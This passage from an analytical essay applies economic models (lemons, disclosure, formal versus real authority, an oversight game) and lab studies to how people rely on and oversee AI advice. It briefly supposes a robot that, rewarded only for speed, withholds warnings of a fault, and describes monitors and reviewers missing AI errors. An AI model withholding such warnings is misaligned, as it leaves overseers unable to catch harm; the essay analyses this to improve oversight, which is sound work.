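Unraveling also requires that proof be free. If the test costs 15, the sellers of the three best tools still gain by testing. The seller of the tool worth 40 would net 25 after paying for the test, but he can get 30 by staying silent along with the seller of the worst tool, so the unraveling stops there. Requiring him to test by law would not necessarily help. Dranove and Jin cite the economist Boyan Jovanovic, who proved that when cost is the only reason for silence, mandatory disclosure makes sellers spend more on disclosure than it is worth to society.

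Limited attention matters here because buyers have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion. If they keep treating an untested tool as average, the two worst tools sell for 60 and their sellers have no reason to disclose anything. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple laboratory game to test whether people draw the right conclusion from nondisclosure. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

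The seller has to know the quality of his own product, and buyers have to know that he knows. Otherwise a developer with bad test results can pass for one that ran no tests. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026) models a sender who investigates in private and has only limited room to misreport what she finds. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. But even a sceptical receiver cannot learn a result that nobody has produced, and a duty to disclose may lead sellers to produce fewer results. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them.

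The argument also requires that quality lie on a single scale that all buyers value in the same way, and that the range of quality on offer be common knowledge. AI tools vary in accuracy, security, speed and other ways, and a developer that has to publish results for only one of these may invest in it and neglect the rest. If buyers underestimate the dangers of a whole class of products, even the seller of the safest one may prefer not to disclose them. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose long-term harm, although some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

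An independent certifier can supply proof that buyers would not accept from the seller, but certifiers have their own interests. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that may reward generous ratings. An AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest.

### Safety work that buyers cannot see

A deployer who can't see a tool's quality before buying it may also be unable to see the developer's effort afterward. Suppose a developer has agreed to test every update to a tool before releasing it. Testing costs the developer 10 per update and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%. A failure costs the deployer 1,000, so the testing is worth 40 to the deployer. The developer will test only if it must pay a penalty of at least 250 for each failure, because 0.04 × 250 = 10. If the deployer can trace only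 half of all failures to the update, the penalty for each traced failure must be at least 500.

A shared reputation gives each developer little incentive to improve its tool. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge quality by a market-wide statistic, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group rather than to the seller who provides it. If fifty developers share a reputation and one of them makes its tool worth 25 more to buyers, the average value rises by 0.5, and all fifty can charge 0.5 more.

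Making the developer pay for every failure would solve this but create a second moral hazard. Like a fully insured driver, a deployer that recovers all its losses has less reason to take care, in this case by checking the tool's output.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

The clerk may overrule any draft, but she has no basis for doing so if she has not read the file. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior keeps the right to overrule a subordinate, and both can spend effort on finding out which project is best. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she does not, she does best to rubber-stamp his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse, and he then has real authority.

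Put the clerk in the superior's place and an AI that always has a draft ready in the subordinate's. The right decision is worth *B* to her, and following the draft is worth *cB* on average, where *c* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the drafts match what she would decide if she knew the file. She learns the truth about a file with probability *E*, at an effort of *kE*²/2. Her expected payoff is

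EB + (1 − E)cB − kE²/2,

and it is greatest at E = (1 − c)B/k. With *B* = 1, *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 1, she learns the truth about 40% of files and the AI's draft settles the other 60%. If overload doubles *k*, the draft settles 80%. Her formal authority has not changed.

Moral hazard arises when the reviewer chooses how much to check and has less at stake in a right decision than her employer does. If a right decision is worth 1 to her employer but only 0.25 to her, she learns the truth about 10% of files, while her employer would want 40%. Her employer cannot require the extra checking in her contract because it sees only her approvals.

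Adding a second reviewer can make this worse. Suppose two reviewers split the original stake equally, and only one of them needs to learn the truth. Each knows that the other may catch the error. In the example, each learns the truth about 17% of files, and at least one does so for 31%, compared with 40% for a single reviewer with the whole stake. Aghion and Tirole show that this free-riding reduces checking when the effort cost has the form used here, though more reviewers can mean more checking under other cost functions. They also find that urgency leads to cursory investigation.

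In their theory, a superior's loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This benefit probably does not carry over to AI. A drafting system does not work harder on a file when the clerk is unlikely to read it, so an office that overloads its reviewers may lose control without gaining any initiative.

Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until her subordinate has ruled out the harmful options, provided he can supply evidence that she can verify. The clerk could likewise return every draft that arrives without the bank statement and the income calculation, though she would then have to look at both.

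### A warning that would not be heeded

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may keep quiet because he wants a different project. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that a warning can fail even when both parties want the same thing. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the floor operator cannot see. The operator knows how much she would mind a toppled stack, but the robot does not.

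The robot can go ahead with the grasp (*play*) or *ask*. At the same time, the operator chooses whether to *trust* the proposal or *oversee* it if the robot asks. She can stop the robot only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee. Both receive the same reward. For this operator, the grasp is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not, and stopping is worth 0. Asking lowers the reward by 100, and overseeing does not lower it. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is faulty. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds a toppled stack. If she does not mind, she would want the grasp to go ahead whether or not the bracket is sound.

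Suppose the bracket is faulty. Under the short-sighted rule, the operator ignores that the robot is asking and relies on her prior belief. She therefore values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and trusts it. Since asking would carry a penalty of 100 and change nothing, the robot's best move is to play, and the stack falls. She would have overseen the grasp only if she had put the chance of a fault above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

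The team optimum is the best plan the two could agree on in advance. The robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, and an operator who minds a toppled stack stops it whenever it asks. This is worthwhile if the expected harm avoided exceeds the 100 lost by asking, which requires the robot's probability that she minds to be above 100/840, or about 12%. Her prior belief about the bracket no longer matters, because she knows it is faulty whenever the robot asks. Compared with always playing, the plan gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal.

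Avoidable harm occurs between the two rules, when the robot's probability that the operator minds is above 12% and the operator's own probability of a fault is 34% or less. The average loss is greatest at the 34% limit. An operator who puts the chance of a fault at 33% loses about 106 per proposal compared with the team optimum, while one who puts it at 35% loses nothing, because she is worried enough to act when the robot asks.

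Credible communication closes the region by making the robot's request evidence of a fault. This works only if both sides know under what conditions the robot asks, and if it asks sparingly. If it asked about every grasp, a request would leave her belief at 30% and she would go back to trusting. The rarer the faults, the fewer false alarms the robot can raise before she ignores its requests. If only 5% of brackets were faulty, Bayes' rule implies that she would stop heeding the robot once it also asked about more than roughly 10% of the safe grasps.

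### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also follow honest advice and still do worse. Suppose a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate that a patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of disease, and a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance if the two flags rest on independent evidence. If the AI just repeats the physician's reading of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%. A physician who treats the two flags as independent, an error called correlation neglect, will believe it is 83.1%.

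To study partial overlap, Amin and colleagues assume that the human and the AI each average some clues from a common pool in order to estimate a number. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, measures how much the clues reveal. Let *p* be the precision of the human's prior knowledge, *h* that of her clues and *a* that of the AI's, and let ρ be the share of the AI's clues that she already has. If she treats all the AI's clues as new, her average squared error is

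1/T + 2ρa/T², with T = p + h + a.

Without the AI, it is 1/(p + h). The AI always helps if ρ is below one half. If ρ is above one half, the AI helps only if *a* exceeds (p + h)(2ρ − 1).

Suppose the clerk has to estimate a household's income and has ten clues, each with a precision of 0.1. Her prior knowledge is as informative as another ten clues. She already has two-thirds of the AI's clues.

| AI's clues (already hers) | Clerk alone | Clerk with AI, double-counting | Clerk with AI, combining correctly | AI alone |
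|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.769 |
| 9 (6) | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.462 | 0.526 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.455 |

In the first row, the AI offers one new clue and two that the clerk already has. The clerk gives too much weight to the old clues and any errors in them, which does more harm than the new clue does good, so the office would do better to withhold the AI. With nine clues the AI helps, and with twelve it does better alone than with a clerk who double-counts. A clerk who combined the evidence correctly would gain from the AI in every row.

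Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better option if AI keeps improving and people never get better at using it. In their model, the clerk also knows exactly how precise each source is, so her only mistake is about how much the sources overlap. The researchers suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. An interface that marked which of the AI's clues were new to the clerk would address the same problem.

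### Honesty, shared goals and repetition

The models make very different assumptions about how the informed party behaves.

| Model | Honesty | Goals | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons | Sellers can claim anything, so claims carry no weight | Opposed | None |
| Unraveling | Sellers can stay silent but cannot lie | Opposed | None |
| Formal and real authority | The subordinate may offer proof or only a suggestion | Partly shared | None in the basic model |
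| Oversight game | An ask is truthful if both sides follow the agreed plan | Fully shared | One round, with partial results for many |
| Overlapping evidence | The AI passes on what its clues indicate | No separate goal for the AI | None |

Tong's game depends heavily on shared goals. If training had rewarded the robot only for fast picks, asking would only delay it, and its silence would not show that the bracket was sound. The operator could then use the unraveling argument by requiring a sensor reading that proves the bracket sound before each fast grasp, and treating a missing reading as a sign of a fault. This would work without shared goals, but only if the robot could not fake the reading and she had time to look at it.

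Repeated interaction can substitute for proof. Akerlof observed that a buyer who regrets a purchase can avoid the brand in future. Reputation has a weakness, though. Dranove and Jin, drawing on earlier theory, note that a certifier can report accurately for years and then exploit the trust it has earned. In Tong's game, an operator who updates her beliefs only between rounds can still learn when the robot asks, which lowers its payoff by 100. She lets the first bad grasp through but stops such grasps from the next round onward.

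The operator can also learn from the damage. A faulty bracket causes a dropped item or a toppled stack 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so she usually finds out after one bad grasp. Less visible harm takes longer to recognise. Suppose the average payoffs are the same, but the only sign of trouble is a complaint, which follows 10% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. Tong's bounds then imply that, on average, between 9 and 42 harmful actions would go through before she became worried enough to oversee. If complaints were equally common after harmful and safe actions, she would never learn.

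## How studies measure reliance and oversight

To test these models on people, researchers have to measure how much people rely on an AI system and how well they oversee it. The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows very little on its own.

### Approvals and catches

Approval rates alone, including those for coding agents, do not show how well reviewers tell dangerous requests from safe ones. Suppose an AI system sends a reviewer 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average she stops only 0.9 dangerous requests and blocks about 29 safe ones. A reviewer who approves everything stops no dangerous requests, and her approval rate is just three points higher.

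Two rates separate these reviewers:

catch rate = dangerous requests stopped / all dangerous requests

false-alarm rate = safe requests stopped / all safe requests

The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe requests the reviewer rejects. Studies need to report both, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches everything. A perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, while one who rejects 3% of requests at random scores about 3% on both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell dangerous requests from safe ones and how suspicious they must be before they reject one. If reviewers become more suspicious but no better at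 telling the requests apart, both rates rise.

In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the dangerous requests, so researchers place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real AI outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the seeded errors, and missed omissions about as often as outright mistakes. Such catch rates cover only the kinds of error that researchers thought to include.

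### Following advice and changing one's mind

Laboratory studies usually ask for two answers. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple measures for such data:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer / decisions with initial disagreement

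Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Suppose two clerks each decide the same 100 claims with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Working alone, each clerk is right on 70. The clerk and the AI are both right on 60 claims and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the clerk on 10. Each clerk switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those 30. Clerk A switches regardless of what is in the file, while clerk B keeps her own answer only on files with back payments, which the AI handles badly.

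| Measure | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 94% | 94% |
| Switch fraction | 80% | 80% |
| Correct advice adopted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice resisted | 20% | 40% |
| Correct final decisions | 78% | 82% |

Clerk A does worse than the AI would have done alone and clerk B does better, though they agree with it equally often. The third and fourth rows show the difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed this pair of measures under the names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

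correct advice adopted = switches to a correct AI answer / cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI right

wrong advice resisted = correct answers kept / cases where the person was initially right and the AI wrong

The two measures leave out every case in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer. Simpler percentages are hard to interpret because they include those cases. Clerk A's final answer matches the AI's on 18 of its 20 wrong recommendations, but on 10 of those 18 she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

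Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Without explanations of the AI's advice, participants adopted 29.6% of correct advice and resisted 71.9% of wrong advice. They therefore adopted 28.1% of wrong advice, almost the same share as for correct advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy slipped from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw the advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants adopted 38.9% of correct advice and resisted 69.5% of wrong advice, a wider but still modest gap between how often they adopted correct and wrong advice.

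A single reliance score can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the AI's answer, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. A score can also improve when people judge advice no better than before, because following a usually correct AI more often can raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but it found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

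A drawback of asking for an initial answer is that it changes the task. The acceptance rule of Holstein and colleagues describes a person who saves effort by not solving the problem herself. Unlike the clerk, who sees the draft first, a participant who has to answer before seeing the advice has already spent that effort, so the design removes much of the temptation the theory describes.

### Weight of advice

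When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a clerk first estimates a household's income at $2,000 a month, the AI suggests $2,400 and she settles on $2,100, the weight she gives the advice is 100/400 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates and 1 that she adopted the AI's figure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used this measure because a person whose final estimate is close to the AI's may have moved a long way towards the advice or may have been close to it from the start.

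Weights can fall below 0 or above 1. Knowledge at Wharton's account of experiments on predicting speed-date outcomes gives the example of a user who starts at 25%, sees an AI prediction of 50% and moves to 75%. Her weight is 2. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It is also unstable when the two are close. If the clerk had started at $2,390, a final answer of $2,410 would also give a weight of 2, even though it overshoots the advice by only $10.

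Weight of advice measures how much advice influences a person's estimate, and the right amount depends on how good the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates this weight to *r*, the precision a person attributes to the AI divided by the precision of her own estimate. If she weights the two estimates consistently with these precisions, the AI's advice gets a weight of r/(1 + r). A clerk who thinks the AI is three times as precise as she is should therefore give its advice a weight of 0.75. That weight would be far too high if the AI were actually no more precise than she is, or if it had relied on the same evidence.

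### The ideal decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case, and uses those rates to choose the better answer to follow. This comparison allows for errors that nobody could have caught.

Suppose 12 of the clerks' 30 disagreements with the AI involve back payments. The AI is right in 4 of those 12 and in 16 of the other 18. The ideal decision-maker keeps the clerk's answer on the 12 and follows the AI on the 18, so she is right on 8 + 16 = 24 of the disagreements and on 84 of the 100 claims. Always following the AI would get 80 right, so combining the clerks' answers with the AI's adds at most 4. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts wrong advice twice, because nothing in those two files distinguishes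 them from the 16 in which the AI is right.

Clerk A gets 78 claims right, 6 fewer than the ideal. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did. For clerk A that is 24 times out of 30. The best way to reach 24 is to follow the AI on the 18 ordinary files and on 6 of the back-payment files, which gives 82 correct claims on average. Clerk A's shortfall then has two parts:

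- reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom: 84 − 82 = 2 claims
- discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong files: 82 − 78 = 4 claims

Clerk B has the same reliance loss but no discrimination loss. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources, which is 4 claims here.

Separating how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change the explanation for poor results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from following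 the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to rely on the AI less would have gained them almost nothing. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing their answers in addition to the AI's. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

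The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is a different text. If researchers treat the cases they observed as the only possible ones, their ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers in advance, and the losses look too large. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate of the benchmark, and their conclusions held.

Later work asks what a person could still gain from information in front of her. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, reason that any information people use should show up in their decisions. They define the added value of a signal *V*, such as an AI prediction, as

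R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve from what is in the brackets and D stands for the person's decisions. A value near zero means either that the signal is useless or that the person has already made use of what it offers. In data on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. Decisions that people made with the AI carried only about 30%, so much of what the AI had to offer never reached them.

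### Time spent, records opened, tests ordered

The ideal decision-maker reads everything without effort, which real people can't do. A discrimination loss may therefore come from a mistake or from a sensible decision not to read everything.

Time is the simplest measure of attention. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in 6. Lijo argues that researchers should report time saved together with the extra errors that get through. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives a break-even point. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error causes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes of trouble later.

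Speed and errors together don't show whether a reviewer was wrong to hurry. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task it handled badly. They worked faster than colleagues without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or seen little reason to check because so little was at stake. The published data fit both explanations.

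A log of the records people opened and the tests they ordered can show, for example, whether a clerk approved a wrong draft without opening the bank statement or opened it and missed the problem. Whether she was right to leave it closed depends on how often she expected drafts to be wrong and what she stood to lose. In the earlier example of an all-or-nothing check, opening the statement is worthwhile once more than about 7% of drafts are wrong. A clerk who skips the check when 5% are wrong is saving effort sensibly. If 10% are wrong and she believes the figure is 5%, she is misinformed about the AI. If she knows it is 10% and still skips the check, the model cannot explain her behaviour, though habit might. All three cases produce the same log, so an experimenter who wants to distinguish them has to ask clerks what error rate they expect, tell them the true rate or vary the stakes.

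Lijo measured oversight by having an AI reviewer, in place of a person, check a drafter's briefs for wrong figures. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer looked up 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Recording the look-ups made it possible to trace the extra errors to reduced checking. The result does not show how people behave, but the same design would work with human reviewers.

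Raees and Papangelis found that researchers who try to make users engage more with AI advice barely measure whether they do. Questionnaires are a weak substitute for measuring behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### When errors are rare

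The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. This gave the researchers enough errors to study and also gave participants far more reason to doubt the advice than most real users have. By contrast, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

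People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers made up about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The settings also differed because nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory readings, but that should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, where they missed more.

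Seeded errors can distort the behaviour they are meant to measure. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked 290 people on a medical labelling platform to identify cancerous blood cells. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants also labelled images with known answers and got feedback on them. When the share of cancerous cells among these known images rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the work but raised more false alarms. Planting fake targets had a similar effect in one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of breast screening. Detections rose, but false alarms almost tripled, and participants became no better at telling targets from non-targets. If an office plants many errors and tells reviewers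 how they did, the reviewers may therefore be more suspicious during the test than on an ordinary day.

Low stakes may bias results in the opposite direction. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, which gives people little reason to think hard, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Frequent errors probably make participants look more vigilant than real overseers, and small rewards probably do the reverse, but nobody can say in general which effect is larger. Experiments that immediately tell people whether the AI was right also let them correct their opinion of it, whereas the clerk may not find out until a claimant appeals, if ever.

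When errors are rare in a laboratory study, each participant sees few or none. If 3% of the advice in a 16-item experiment were wrong, participants would see an average of about half an error each. Field studies face the same problem. The 50 planted cancers were enough to estimate a miss rate for the whole practice but not for any one radiologist, because they averaged fewer than four per radiologist over nine months.

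## Laboratory experiments on effort, incentives and explanations

If people rely on AI to save effort, they should rely on it less when independent work pays better or when the AI's answers are easier to check. Experimenters can vary the pay or the difficulty of checking while keeping the AI the same, which is rarely possible in an office. The results mostly match the prediction. But some participants did no better than the AI even after researching each question for about twenty minutes, and others rejected good advice that they could have accepted with a click.

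### Paying people for independent work

Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could offset the effort of answering independently. Under their acceptance rule, that effort leads people to accept an AI's answer when their own would be more accurate. They recruited 180 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and gave them five minutes to sort 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's answer, its confidence and any bonus on offer. Participants could accept the answer or go to a grid of all 16 categories, which no longer showed the AI's answer. Because of the time limit, working independently on one photograph left less time for the rest. People and the AI do about equally well on ten of the photographs, the AI does better on another ten, and people do better on the remaining ten.

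Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus if the participant solved it independently | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was below 50% |
| Reliance on the AI | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
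| Accuracy where both do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs finished in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced reliance, as the rule predicts, though probably by less than the table suggests. The researchers' averages give extra weight to participants who behaved uniformly, such as those who never followed the AI. A plain average of the reliance rates they report for the three kinds of photograph is 48% with standard pay, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one. Both bonus schemes also halved the pay for accepting a correct answer, which may account for part of the drop in reliance.

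The targeted bonus directed effort to the photographs where people do better than the AI, and accuracy on them rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The fixed bonus rewarded independent work on every photograph, including those where the AI was better, and brought no such gain. These accuracy differences are less certain than the drop in reliance. The paper reports very small p-values for them, but its own effect sizes imply much weaker evidence. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test would give a t-statistic of about 1.4 for the gain on the photographs where people do better, and about 0.5 for the overall gain of one percentage point. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2.

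Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load, about 0.4 points above a baseline of 4.2 on a standard workload questionnaire, and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person with standard pay, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus therefore led to the fewest correct answers despite the highest accuracy, which would matter to an office with a backlog.

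Some participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve a photograph themselves and then entering the AI's answer from memory. The rate at which participants chose to solve a photograph and gave the AI's answer was 17.3% with standard pay, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 45.4% with the fixed one. These figures include people who honestly reached the same answer as the AI, but some participants wrote that they had copied it for the money. The pace of work also suggests copying, since people with the fixed bonus finished almost 27 photographs in five minutes and chose to solve most of them. The researchers had allowed 20 seconds for each photograph that a participant solved, which was enough for 15.

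### Making answers easier to check

Most earlier experiments found that explaining an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that reading those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

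Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the hard mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that size unaided is slow, but following a highlighted line until it hits a wall is fairly quick.

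The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to use. When they replaced the highlighting with written directions (such as "left, up, right"), overreliance was higher, and no different from when there was no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed the wall, none of the 15 people who saw it overrelied. In another experiment, they raised the pay for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell.

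These results are good evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits rather than deferring to machines whatever the circumstances. But checking was unusually decisive in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The draft that counts a back payment as monthly income has no such visible flaw for the clerk to notice. Participants given the hard mazes also saw only three wrong suggestions each in the main part of the experiment, so the study is better evidence of average behaviour than of any one person's.

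With language models, the effect of an explanation depends on what it lets people check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment on question answering, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the correct answer, but a consistent explanation of a wrong answer gives them no such clue.

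### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make people think even when they don't find it worthwhile. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's snap judgments. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the forcing design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

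When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw ordinary explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. The forcing designs also raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the damage from bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that making people answer first works better than the other two.

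Forcing did not improve overall performance either. Participants identified the ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised the overall rate by almost five points. Participants must have done worse on meals where the AI was right, which offset most of that gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise note that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and wrong suggestions.

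This fits an account based on effort, because someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves less by accepting a suggestion without thought. But she may not use the time well. Participants also had to choose a replacement ingredient. When the suggestions were wrong, forcing significantly improved results on the complete task only for people who said they enjoy demanding thought.

### Raising the stakes with language models

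A language model will answer almost any question, so people who use one can easily avoid admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animation, because the language model used in the experiments almost always got these wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing if they declined to answer.

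Money changed behaviour in the direction the acceptance rule predicts. In the experiment that reminded participants of the stakes at every question, money reduced the number of questions on which those with access to AI asked for its advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. But people without AI got about 27% right. They also declined to answer 41% of questions when money was at stake, compared with 8% for people who could consult the AI. The pattern was much the same in another experiment, where the advice appeared without any request.

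With these payoffs, answering makes sense only for participants who think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In one of the experiments, participants with access to AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average but were right 17% of the time. Answering made sense given their confidence, but they lost about six cents per question on average.

Relying on such bad advice could have been sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot be. Participants did not know that the model failed on these questions, and someone used to good answers from AI could reasonably have expected another. The experiments show that higher stakes reduce reliance and that people can be badly wrong about the AI they rely on, but not that people knowingly preferred poor answers to the effort of thinking.

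Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern in 1,372 people who solved short reasoning puzzles. They secretly varied whether a language-model assistant was accurate. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was accurate and fell by 15 when it was faulty. Payment and feedback on each puzzle changed how well people did, as incentives had in the maze experiments, but much of the overreliance remained and faulty advice still did harm.

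### Research that made wrong answers more convincing

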